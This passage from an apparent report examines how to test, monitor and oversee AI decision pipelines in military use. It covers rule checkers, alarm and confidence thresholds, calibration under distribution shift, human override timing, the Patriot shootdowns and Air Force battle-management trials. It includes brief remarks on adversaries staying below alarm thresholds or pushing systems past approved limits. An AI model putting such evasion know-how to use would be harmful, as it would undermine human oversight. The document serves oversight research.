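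Sceptics could reply that a force can make agents behave more like conventional software by erasing their memory at every change of watch, fixing their list of tools and requiring them to exchange filled-in forms instead of free text. Most of the eight assumptions would then hold much better. The agents would lose some of the usefulness the force bought them for, since an incoming officer could no longer draw on the information the system had built up overnight. Nobody has published a measurement of that loss, and it might be worth accepting.

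Richard and colleagues prefer to keep agents flexible but approve them for a narrower range of uses. An agent might be approved only to suggest reconnaissance flights over one sea area, using named data sources. Developers of driverless cars similarly define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that war is harder to describe in advance than a road, and that an enemy will try to push the system outside its approved limits.

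A separate program can support those limits by applying rules to each action just before the agent carries it out. One rule could block any strike option that rests on a single observation more than an hour old. Testers can examine such a rule far more thoroughly than they can examine the agent. But the program can check only precisely stated conditions. It can verify that a position has a date and two identifiers, but not that the battery is there. It cannot check an instruction as vague as "support the commander's intent".

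Some of the proposed rules ensure compliance only with a stated probability, which can leave a large risk of violation over a long mission. If each action independently has a 99 percent chance of complying, an agent has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 actions without a violation. For actions that could kill someone, the rule has to block the action outright.

Expiring approval deals with gradual change and is the part with the least evidence behind it. Richard and colleagues suggest that measured changes in behaviour, as well as declared changes to the software, could reopen an approval, but they say the right trigger is unknown. A trigger that is too sensitive will take the system out of service whenever the situation changes, and one that is too loose will miss the slow drift it is meant to catch.

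Narrow roles and fixed rules are worth adopting now because they limit harm even if the tests missed something. Any expiry date is currently a guess, but setting one is a sensible precaution.

### Ninety days with the same agents

A long trial could replace the guess with a measurement. Researchers would build a pipeline of three or four agents on a current model and test each agent separately. Using only those results, they would write down predictions of the assembled system's success rate, the share of injected faults it would catch at each handoff, and the share that would reach the final recommendation without any sign of trouble. They would then assemble the agents, inject all 14 failure modes with at least 250 matched runs for each, and compare the results with the predictions.

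The second stage would measure how long the results last. Staff officers would use the pipeline in exercises for 90 days, letting its memory grow, while researchers kept a second copy frozen as it was on the first day. Researchers would repeat the fault injections on both after 30, 60 and 90 days, using a copy of the fielded system so that the tests left nothing in the fielded system's memory. They would also test a third version, with its memory erased at every change of watch, to measure how much performance the force gives up for stability.

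If predictions based on testing the agents separately fell within the assembled system's ordinary variation, testers could approve new combinations largely from tests of their parts. Otherwise, each new combination would need its own test campaign, which the automated runs make practical. If the fielded system caught as many faults after 90 days as on day 1, a single approval could reasonably last 90 days for that role. If its performance had dropped by day 30, approval would have to expire sooner, and a force that could not retest every month would be better off using the version that does not retain memory.

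## Resetting alarm and confidence thresholds from test results

When a test campaign finds faults that the pipeline missed, the easiest response is to make its alarms more sensitive. This may take only a one-line change to a settings file, but the alarms will also go off more often when nothing is wrong. Operators who get too many false alarms stop responding to alarms, so the crew can end up acting on fewer real faults than before.

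### Misses, false alarms and the curve between them

A monitor may score each case for signs of a fault and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms on sound cases. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows, for every possible threshold, the share of faults caught against the share of sound cases that set off an alarm.

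Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve. To reduce both kinds of mistake, engineers have to raise the curve, for example with a second sensor, a better model or more time to collect evidence. Tests can still improve a threshold by showing that it is at the wrong point on the curve for the job.

In an invented example, one case in 1,000 contains a fault, and testers compare two thresholds over 100,000 cases.

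| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults caught | 95% | 70% |
| Share of sound cases that set off an alarm | 2% | 0.1% |
| Faults caught | 95 | 70 |
| Faults missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5%, or 1 in 22 | 41% |

With the loose threshold, an operator who checks 22 alarms will typically find one fault. The threshold looks excellent on the first two lines, but sound cases outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so false alarms on even 2 percent of them far outnumber the real alarms.

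### Setting the threshold from costs

Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *q* be the probability of a fault, given the evidence. Staying silent has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a miss, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is worth raising when silence would cost more. Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a condition on the evidence:

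raise an alarm when *L* > (cost of false alarm / cost of miss) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Here *p* is the fault rate, and the evidence ratio *L* is how many times likelier the evidence is with a fault than without one. At one fault per 1,000 cases, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 999. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, an alarm makes sense only when *L* is at least 999. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, an *L* of 10 is enough.

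In the table, the loose threshold catches 25 more faults than the other but gives 1,898 more false alarms. It is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 76 times as bad as a false alarm.

The harm done by missed faults and false alarms is hard to put in numbers in military settings. A missed IFF fault could lead an air-defence crew to shoot down a friendly jet, while a false alarm could make them hesitate over a real missile, and the relative harm of the two errors differs between a quiet patrol and a raid. The rule also ignores the delay that a stricter alarm often brings, and it treats every false alarm as equally harmful, though the hundredth of a watch may do more harm than the first. Writing down a ratio of the two harms is still useful, because every threshold implies one. A force that chooses the strict threshold over the loose one is acting as if a miss did less harm than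 76 false alarms.

### Faults are far commoner in tests than in service

Testers inject faults into a large share of their runs because waiting for natural ones would take too long. Suppose half the runs contain a fault. With the loose threshold, 100 faulty runs give 95 real alarms and 100 sound runs give 2 false ones, so 98 percent of alarms are real. In service, only 4.5 percent of the same monitor's alarms are real, because faults are much rarer. Engineers who picked the threshold that made the fewest mistakes in the test would require an evidence ratio of only 1. If missed faults and false alarms are equally harmful, they should require a ratio of 999 in service.

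Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the results to match service, as in importance sampling. Each sound run should count 999 times as much as each faulty one. If the model outputs a probability, engineers can correct that directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, describes the adjustment as a shift in the log-odds. This is the same as multiplying the model's odds of a fault by the ratio of the fault odds in service to the fault odds in the test. A score of 99 percent in the test means odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1/999 gives about 0.1 to 1, a probability of 9 percent.

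This works only if faults in service look like the injected ones but occur less often. If the mix of faults also differs, each class of fault needs its own weight. Since the fault rate is uncertain and an enemy can raise it, a careful engineer would compute the threshold for a range of rates. For example, at one fault in 200 cases, the factor of 999 falls to 199.

Injection campaigns also measure misses much better than false alarms. A thousand fault-free runs would produce about one false alarm at the strict threshold, which is too few to tell a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.3 percent. Ordinary operating records have the opposite weakness. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, followed 150 trucks fitted with collision-avoidance systems for a year. Researchers sampled 6,000 activations to judge their reliability, but in more than 3 million miles they found no rear-end crash of the type the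 systems are meant to prevent. The data could therefore show which alarms were unnecessary, but gave almost no information about how often the systems would miss a real crash. A force needs injected faults to estimate the miss rate and routine records to estimate the false-alarm rate.

### Confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions

Many pipelines use a model's stated confidence as the score, for example by accepting identifications above 90 percent and sending the rest to a person. The threshold can be taken at face value only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. Calibration alone does not make a model useful, because it is a property of averages. In the example above, a monitor that gave every case a 0.1 percent chance of a fault would be perfectly calibrated but would never find one.

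A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen using test cases with known answers. With two possible labels, a raw score of 4 means 98 percent confidence, and dividing it by 2 lowers the confidence to 88 percent. The division doesn't change the order of the cases, so the ROC curve stays the same. The repaired confidence scores are trustworthy, on average, for cases like the test cases used to choose the number.

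*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program trained on images of a single surface-to-surface missile, taken at a slant. Testers then gave it a different kind of image, from another sensor, that showed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data.

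A threshold of 85 percent, set on the original images, would have let most of those wrong answers through. Recalibration on overhead images would have lowered the stated confidence to about 25 percent, and the program would then have passed nearly everything to a person. That would be safer, but the program would no longer work as a target recogniser. The example is limited evidence because it comes from an official's remarks, the article does not give the number of images, and the program is five years old.

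More recent models have the same weakness, at least in satellite imagery. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied temperature scaling to models that classify such images, using clean images to choose the scaling, and then added cloud. In one case under severe cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40.0 percentage points before scaling and 40.3 after. Combining several models helped only partly. A different output layer, based on a statistical method known as a Gaussian process, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, so better design can reduce some of the problem.

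It is less clear whether newer models will solve this problem by themselves. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models trained on more data tended to lose less accuracy and calibration in unfamiliar conditions. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that training language models on human feedback, a standard step in making them helpful, worsens their calibration at every size. When a force replaces a model, it should therefore measure the new model's calibration on its own sensors and in the weather it expects.

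### Sets of possible answers

With conformal prediction, the system instead returns a set of labels that probably includes the right one. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the usual method. Testers take *n* cases with known answers and score how badly the model's output fits the right answer in each. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest. For an allowed error rate of *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The system returns every label whose score is no higher than this threshold.

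With 99 invented calibration cases and a 10 percent error rate, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the score is one minus the model's confidence in the right label, and the 90th smallest is 0.7, the system returns every label that the model gives at least 30 percent confidence. For a track rated 55 percent hostile, 40 percent friendly and 5 percent neutral, it returns "hostile or friendly", which is a clear signal to ask a person.

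The set is guaranteed to contain the right label at least 90 percent of the time, even with a poor model, though a poor model returns larger sets. The guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that nothing about their order or origin sets them apart. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations of this assumption are very common and can make the sets misleading. A new sensor, season or theatre can violate the assumption.

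Even where the coverage guarantee holds, it applies only to the average across all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a system can reach 90 percent coverage by covering every familiar case and failing on all the unfamiliar ones. If nine tracks in ten are airliners and the tenth is a friendly fighter, the prediction sets could include the right label for every airliner and for none of the fighters. Testers can instead require 90 percent coverage within each group if they know the groups in advance and have enough examples of each.

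If testers know how the new conditions differ, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble those conditions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, adjusted the threshold using unlabelled examples from the new conditions. On standard image datasets, this recovered some of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger. In a military pipeline, larger sets mean more cases for people to resolve.

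An enemy is a harder problem than a change of weather because the enemy chooses the cases the system sees. Robust versions of conformal prediction widen the threshold to allow for attacks up to a fixed strength, but an enemy has no reason to stay within that limit. An enemy who learns where an alarm threshold lies can keep just below it, or can set off false alarms until the crew raises the threshold.

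### How pilots set the F-16's limit

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a rare documented case of a military system whose threshold was set from tests with its users. It predicts the aircraft's path over a digital terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. It uses conventional software, but its designers faced the same choice between misses and false alarms as designers of AI systems.

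Earlier ground collision systems only warned the pilot. According to Air Force Magazine, engineers had put six such systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate. The warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often annoyed other pilots by coming too early. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) found in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots soon learned to ignore such warnings or switched the systems off.

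A flight-test programme in 1997 measured how early was too early. As Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) recount in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, to reveal whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery no earlier than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. (Air Force Magazine quotes a programme manager who measured the 1.5 seconds from impact, but the last possible recovery comes before that.)

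That 1.5 seconds became the error budget for the whole system. The engineers needed safety margins for errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's position and the predicted pull-up, and together these margins could not exceed 1.5 seconds. For example, margins of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 seconds (invented figures) would total 1.7 seconds. The engineers would then have to improve the data or the prediction, because they could not trigger the recovery earlier. They eventually set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left.

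Automatic recovery starts too late for a pilot to react, which is largely why it works. A warning has to come early, when many dives that look dangerous will still end safely. Automatic recovery can wait until almost none would end safely without it. Removing the human reaction time therefore improved the whole tradeoff between catching real dangers and avoiding false alarms. A targeting tool can't use this solution if policy requires a person to decide.

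Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, reports that the designers of the collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the mission. This unusual order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. A version that prevents 98 percent of crashes when on, but that pilots switch off for a quarter of their flying, would prevent about 74 percent overall, fewer than a version that prevents 90 percent and stays on. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

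The ground collision avoidance system has performed well in service, though most of the figures come from people with a stake in it. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, which is selling the system to Israel, as saying that it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. There is less public data on false alarms. A pilot quoted by the website Fighter Sweep recalled three unneeded recoveries in 1,000 hours of flying by one squadron, and many early complaints about recoveries during strafing runs. At that rate, 4,000 hours of flying would produce 12 unneeded recoveries, the same as the number of aircraft reported saved since 2014. Pilots may tolerate this because an unneeded recovery usually takes only a few seconds, while a pilot usually dies if the system fails to act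 when needed.

### The same kind of system in a light aircraft

A high protection rate does little to show whether a threshold is right. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA's ground-collision system, tuned for the Cessna 172, a small civilian aeroplane. They simulated more than 60,000 conditions and found a protection rate of 98.45 percent. Lyons and colleagues give almost the same figure, up to 98 percent of past accidents, as the design goal for the F-16.

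The team then ran the software on position records from more than 8,000 real flights. None of the flights had hit the ground, so any activation would have been unnecessary. The software activated at least once on 34 percent of them, mostly near airports, where pilots fly low on purpose. A threshold chosen from the simulations alone would have looked close to ideal.

NASA's software already tried to reduce nuisance activations by blocking activations in zones around runways. In one month of data, the zones raised the share of flights without an activation from 40 to 66 percent and cut the number of activations from 3,482 to 1,819. However, the system offers no protection inside the zones. Some of the remaining activations may be artefacts, because the records lack the aircraft's bank angle and the wind, so the researchers had to estimate the bank angle and leave out the wind. But most simulated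 recoveries cleared the ground by more than the system's 50-foot buffer, which suggests that it acts too early. Hook and colleagues suggest giving up some protection to reduce nuisance activations.

### Retesting after a change

In a pipeline, the alarms from one stage add to the work of the next. Suppose the monitor in the first example handles 10,000 cases a day, ten of them faulty, and an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm. The strict threshold produces 17 alarms, which the analyst can check in under an hour and a half, finding seven faults. The loose threshold produces 209, which would take more than 17 hours. The analyst can check only 96 of these in an eight-hour shift, and if they are chosen at random, they will contain between four and five real faults on average.

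The more sensitive alarm therefore leads to fewer discoveries, even if the analyst never makes a mistake. With a second analyst, it leads to more, nearly nine faults against seven. The best threshold depends on staffing, which the monitor's test results don't cover. Similarly, when the designers of ACAS X made it reverse its instructions less often, more of its alerts started mild and needed strengthening.

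Changing a threshold can also invalidate the data used to set it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem in groups of machines that keep a safety margin from one another. Updating the margins changes how the machines move, so new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases and the guarantee may fail. Operators also adapt, for instance by checking less carefully once a new alarm seems to do the checking for them.

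The F-16 programme routinely retested after changes. Skoog's plan repeated checks of the aircraft's existing systems as engineers added features, and scheduled separate flights to look for nuisance activations. Fabara's *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012) reported that a test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base was still testing the automatic ground collision avoidance system more than 25 years after the Pentagon, NASA and Lockheed Martin began working on it together. Retesting takes time, and a force may want the system sooner. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military urged the US Air Force to speed up fitting the system to the rest. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reported in October that the two sides were still testing new flight-control software, which the Americans had released in July.

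The repeat campaign must use faults that engineers did not use to choose the new setting. Suppose they try 20 settings on 40 faults, each setting has a true catch rate of 80 percent, and the settings' results are independent. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will appear to catch about 91 percent, but on new faults it will catch 80 percent. Splitting the faults at random is not enough if many are variants of one incident, because near-copies will end up in both sets. In pipelines built from AI agents, engineers must also allow for ordinary variation between runs.

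### A trial with sealed faults

A force could test whether recalibration works for a given pipeline by predicting the results in advance. An independent team would split a stock of faults into two groups, keeping all variants of an incident in the same group, and lock one group away. Engineers would choose a new threshold using the other group, months of routine records, an estimated fault rate, and a ratio, signed by a commander, that weighs missed faults against false alarms. Before the locked group was opened, they would write down how many of its faults the new threshold should catch, how many false alarms each watch should expect, and how many alarms the crew would have time to check.

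Crews would then work alternate weeks with the old and new thresholds. About 300 sealed faults under each would be enough to measure a catch rate of 70 percent to within roughly 5 points, and 100,000 sound cases would be enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent to within about a fifth of its value. The testers would have to spread the faults thinly, or crews would come to expect them. Because an alarm that nobody checks is no better than a missed fault, the main score would be the number of faults that crews acted on correctly.

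The final weeks would use a sensor or region absent from the tuning data, and then a red team that knew the new threshold. If crews handled more faults in the familiar conditions without too many false alarms, and the predictions held, test results would be a sound basis for setting thresholds in those conditions. If the gain disappeared with the new sensor or region, every change of equipment or theatre would need its own calibration data before anyone relied on the scores. If the red team could stay below any threshold the crew could tolerate, the force would do better to spend its money on a second source of evidence than on further tuning.

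## How long a human override takes

Even a well-chosen alarm threshold helps only if someone can act on the alarm before the damage is done. Override time runs from the start of an anomaly to the moment a human intervention takes effect. The time available runs from the same start to the first irreversible consequence. If a crew can still abort a missile in flight, the time available extends past launch until the missile hits.

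Override time has five parts. A monitor, or a person, detects that something is wrong. The alert reaches the operator, who has to understand the problem and decide what to do, and then the order has to take effect. The override succeeds if

detecting + alerting + understanding + deciding + taking effect < time available.

Automation can lengthen some of these parts. The human-factors research that Richard and colleagues reviewed found that people who monitor a machine notice its failures later than people who operate it, and need time to work out what is happening before they can step in. In studies of people supervising remote or multiple vehicles, the time available was consistently one of the best predictors of whether they took over successfully, and often mattered more than experience.

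Testers need the whole distribution of override times, especially its slow end, because the average is a poor guide to how often a crew will succeed. For example, a crew that has 45 seconds and takes 36 on average will always succeed if every run takes between 33 and 39 seconds. But if eight runs in ten take 30 seconds and the other two take 60, the average is still 36 and the crew fails a fifth of the time.

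The time available for an override also varies, and it tends to be shorter when overrides are slower, because a raid that leaves less time also gives the crew more to look at. Testers who measure the two times in separate exercises and combine them as if they were unrelated will overestimate the chance that the crew can override the system in time.

### The price of a cautious alarm

Part of the detection delay is the price of avoiding false alarms. The statistician Gary Lorden worked out that price in 1971 for a monitor that receives a stream of readings whose pattern changes when a fault begins. Let *γ* be the average number of readings between false alarms, and *I* the information that each reading carries about the fault. When false alarms are rare, even the best possible monitor has a worst-case average delay of roughly

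delay ≈ ln *γ* / *I*.

A reading that carries 0.5 nats of information typically multiplies the odds of a fault by *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. To keep false alarms to one in 10,000 readings, the monitor has to wait until the accumulated evidence favors a fault by about 10,000 to 1. Since ln 10,000 is 9.2, that takes 9.2/0.5, or about 18 readings.

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five readings to the delay. The size of the fault matters more. If the noise follows a bell curve, a reading carries 0.5 nats of information when the fault shifts the average by one standard deviation. A shift twice as large carries four times the information, so the monitor needs only about five readings to raise an alarm. A shift half as large takes about 74. The monitor is therefore slowest to detect small faults, which is dangerous in a pipeline that amplifies them.

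With one reading a second, the 18-reading monitor gives a false alarm about every 2 hours 47 minutes and takes 18 seconds to report a real fault. Taking ten readings a second would cut the delay to about 2.3 seconds without adding false alarms per day, but only if each reading carried as much information as before. Readings taken close together usually share much of their noise, so the gain is smaller. The formula also assumes that engineers know what the readings look like during the fault. A fault they did not anticipate will usually take longer to detect.

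### Two more radar scans

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipeline labels a friendly jet as hostile and that a missile will hit it 45 seconds later unless someone intervenes. The radar completes a scan every four seconds. A monitor compares the jet's movements with its label and raises an alarm after three scans that don't match the label. After some false alarms, engineers raise the threshold to five scans.

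| Part of override time | Three scans (seconds) | Five scans (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 12 | 20 |
| Alerting | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding | 12 | 12 |
| Deciding | 6 | 6 |
| Taking effect | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 44 |
| Margin out of 45 seconds | 9 | 1 |

The extra eight seconds use up nearly all of the margin. The crew still finishes in time on average, but slower runs can miss the deadline. The four parts after detection take 24 seconds on average. This example assumes that their total follows a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve often used for response times, with a median of 22 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the logarithm. With three scans, the crew has 33 seconds for those parts and would finish in time in about 84 percent of runs. With five scans, it has 25 seconds and would finish in time in about 63 percent.

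The change might still be right. A crew that has had fewer false alarms may respond faster to a real one, and if the human part took eight seconds less, the total time would be the same with both settings. Engineers can find out only by timing crews with both settings.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, rated eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall.

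Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery had no assigned role against aircraft, but its rules allowed it to defend itself against such missiles. The crew saw a track labelled as an attacking missile, which could have killed them if the label was right and they hesitated. According to Hawley, they had less than ten seconds to decide.

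No alarm warned the crew that the label was wrong, so they would have had to detect the error themselves, with little information to help them. The Defense Science Board found that the IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships did not reliably share or match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion headquarters. The board also found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

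Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. The board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate could lead to a shootdown. Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to heavy missile attacks, not to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

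After the Tornado shootdown, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders left batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. They apparently wanted a second look at each target. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

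The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor neared the predicted position, it switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew were certain they had engaged a jet. In the 2007 review, Hawley had written that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Flying friendly jets past a battery could expose a misclassification, but reproducing a false track in a test requires injecting interference with a jet nearby.

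An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, arguing that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Operational tests had already found that Patriot misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach operator training. The prevailing culture was "trusting the system without question". Inexperienced soldiers often held key posts and trained largely through routine drills.

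The Defense Science Board recommended that the military fix the identification equipment, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improve track sharing, and give operators more oversight and control of Patriot's actions. The Army Research Laboratory team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and train crews to a much higher level of expertise.

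Giving the crew more control does not give them more time, however. In the Tornado's case, the 18-second monitor described above would have sounded its alarm after the decision time had run out. In the F/A-18 case, the commanders' safeguard turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, which shows the danger of adding human steps without checking how they interact with the automation. Better identification and track sharing look more promising for very short engagements, since they can correct the label before the decision time begins.

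The Army tried a new coordination centre, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser, to give commanders a fuller picture. It still had to prove that the centre could work fast enough. According to Hawley, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the operational test. The review also criticises earlier tests for assuming, without verification, that operators would make up for the system's known errors in classifying tracks. Ten years later, Hawley reported that Patriot crews now learned to question the system's labels, but that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

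### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can test how well people decide, apart from the circumstances of a particular accident. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), had 18 people choose which friendly units should engage which enemy targets. Some received organised information, and others also received recommendations. Correct automation sped up decisions. When the more reliable automation was wrong, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised the information. With less reliable automation, both kinds of support did harm when wrong.

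The researchers concluded that designers who cannot guarantee correct recommendations should let users inspect the underlying data. That is sound advice for a planning staff with an hour, but a Patriot crew with ten seconds has little time to inspect data, so the interface would have to highlight the one fact that contradicts the recommendation.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an adviser described as human or AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected people's choices.

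If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make operators worse at catching errors, by giving them confidence in the tool before they know its limits. However, the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training. Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by saying that identifying an aircraft in the survey required no special expertise, which is less true of identifying one on a real air-defence console.

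In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants made an identification, received advice, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, which runs against the fear that military training makes people defer to machines.

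Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did earned a little course credit. The cadets also took part in May 2025, roughly two years or more after the public, and many people had started using AI chatbots in the meantime. Neither survey recreated a night shift in which the system had been right for six hours before it made a mistake.

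Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This resembles the 2007 result. Testers who measure how well a crew catches errors with an unreliable prototype therefore cannot assume that the figure will hold for the improved version.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials have measured how much AI speeds up planning. In each trial, software teams have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers who assign aircraft and weapons to tasks.

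In the second trial, in summer 2025, the tools chose weapons for identified targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that they produced recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, and were as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who helped oversee the work, gave a less favourable assessment in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI wrote ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

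That is a 400-fold gain in speed per plan, but it leaves out the time needed to check the plans. If an officer spends, say, one minute checking each, ten plans take ten minutes and eight seconds. The gain per plan then drops to about fivefold, assuming the human plans need no checking. A subtle mistake may well take longer than a minute to find.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to review 6,000. Officers would instead look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would largely determine the decision. Richard and colleagues warn that when the number of items an officer must monitor depends on the system's output, the officer has the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. If officers approve nearly everything, the system is in effect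 making the decisions.

In the third trial, that autumn, American, Canadian and British personnel planned more complicated operations. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. But Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under stress. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the briefing data for it, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

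The 97 percent figure came from a simulation that could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Claude's example of a subtle mistake in the second trial was one caused by weather, so the later result does not show that the tools had overcome that weakness.

A more reliable tool can be safer even if it makes people less watchful. In the second trial, 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid before a simple correction. At that rate, 300 of 1,000 plans would be bad. If officers caught 80 percent of the bad plans and rejected no good ones, they would approve 760 plans, of which 60, or 8 percent, would be bad. If 97 percent of the plans were valid but complacent officers caught only 20 percent of the bad ones, they would approve 994 plans, of which 24, or 2.4 percent, would be bad. These catch rates are invented. Fewer bad plans get through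 in the second case, but the safety comes almost entirely from the software, so if a fault lowered the software's validity, officers would miss most of the additional bad plans.

Later trials have linked several tools together. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a May 2026 trial that linked three functions: identifying entities, matching weapons to them and drafting plans. An air battle manager said that the team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. This five- or six-fold gain is far below the 400-fold figure for generating plans, but it is probably a better guide to how much faster a headquarters staffed by people can work.

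The public results mostly concern speed, workload and the validity of plans. Operators in the third trial grew more trusting, which the Air Force presents as progress, though more trust is good only if the tool is reliable. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes software that measured each run in real time and quotes a researcher who said that well-designed teaming frees operators' attention. None of these accounts includes the share of wrong recommendations that operators caught or how long they took to catch them. The Air Force could obtain both figures by planting errors in the next trial, since the scenarios, crews and timing software already exist.

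### When no person is fast enough

If even a fast crew could not override the system in time, a machine has to intervene. Engineers often use a Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple backup that they can verify thoroughly, and switches to the backup when the system nears a limit. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system and the flight guardrails tested on the X-62 follow the same basic idea.

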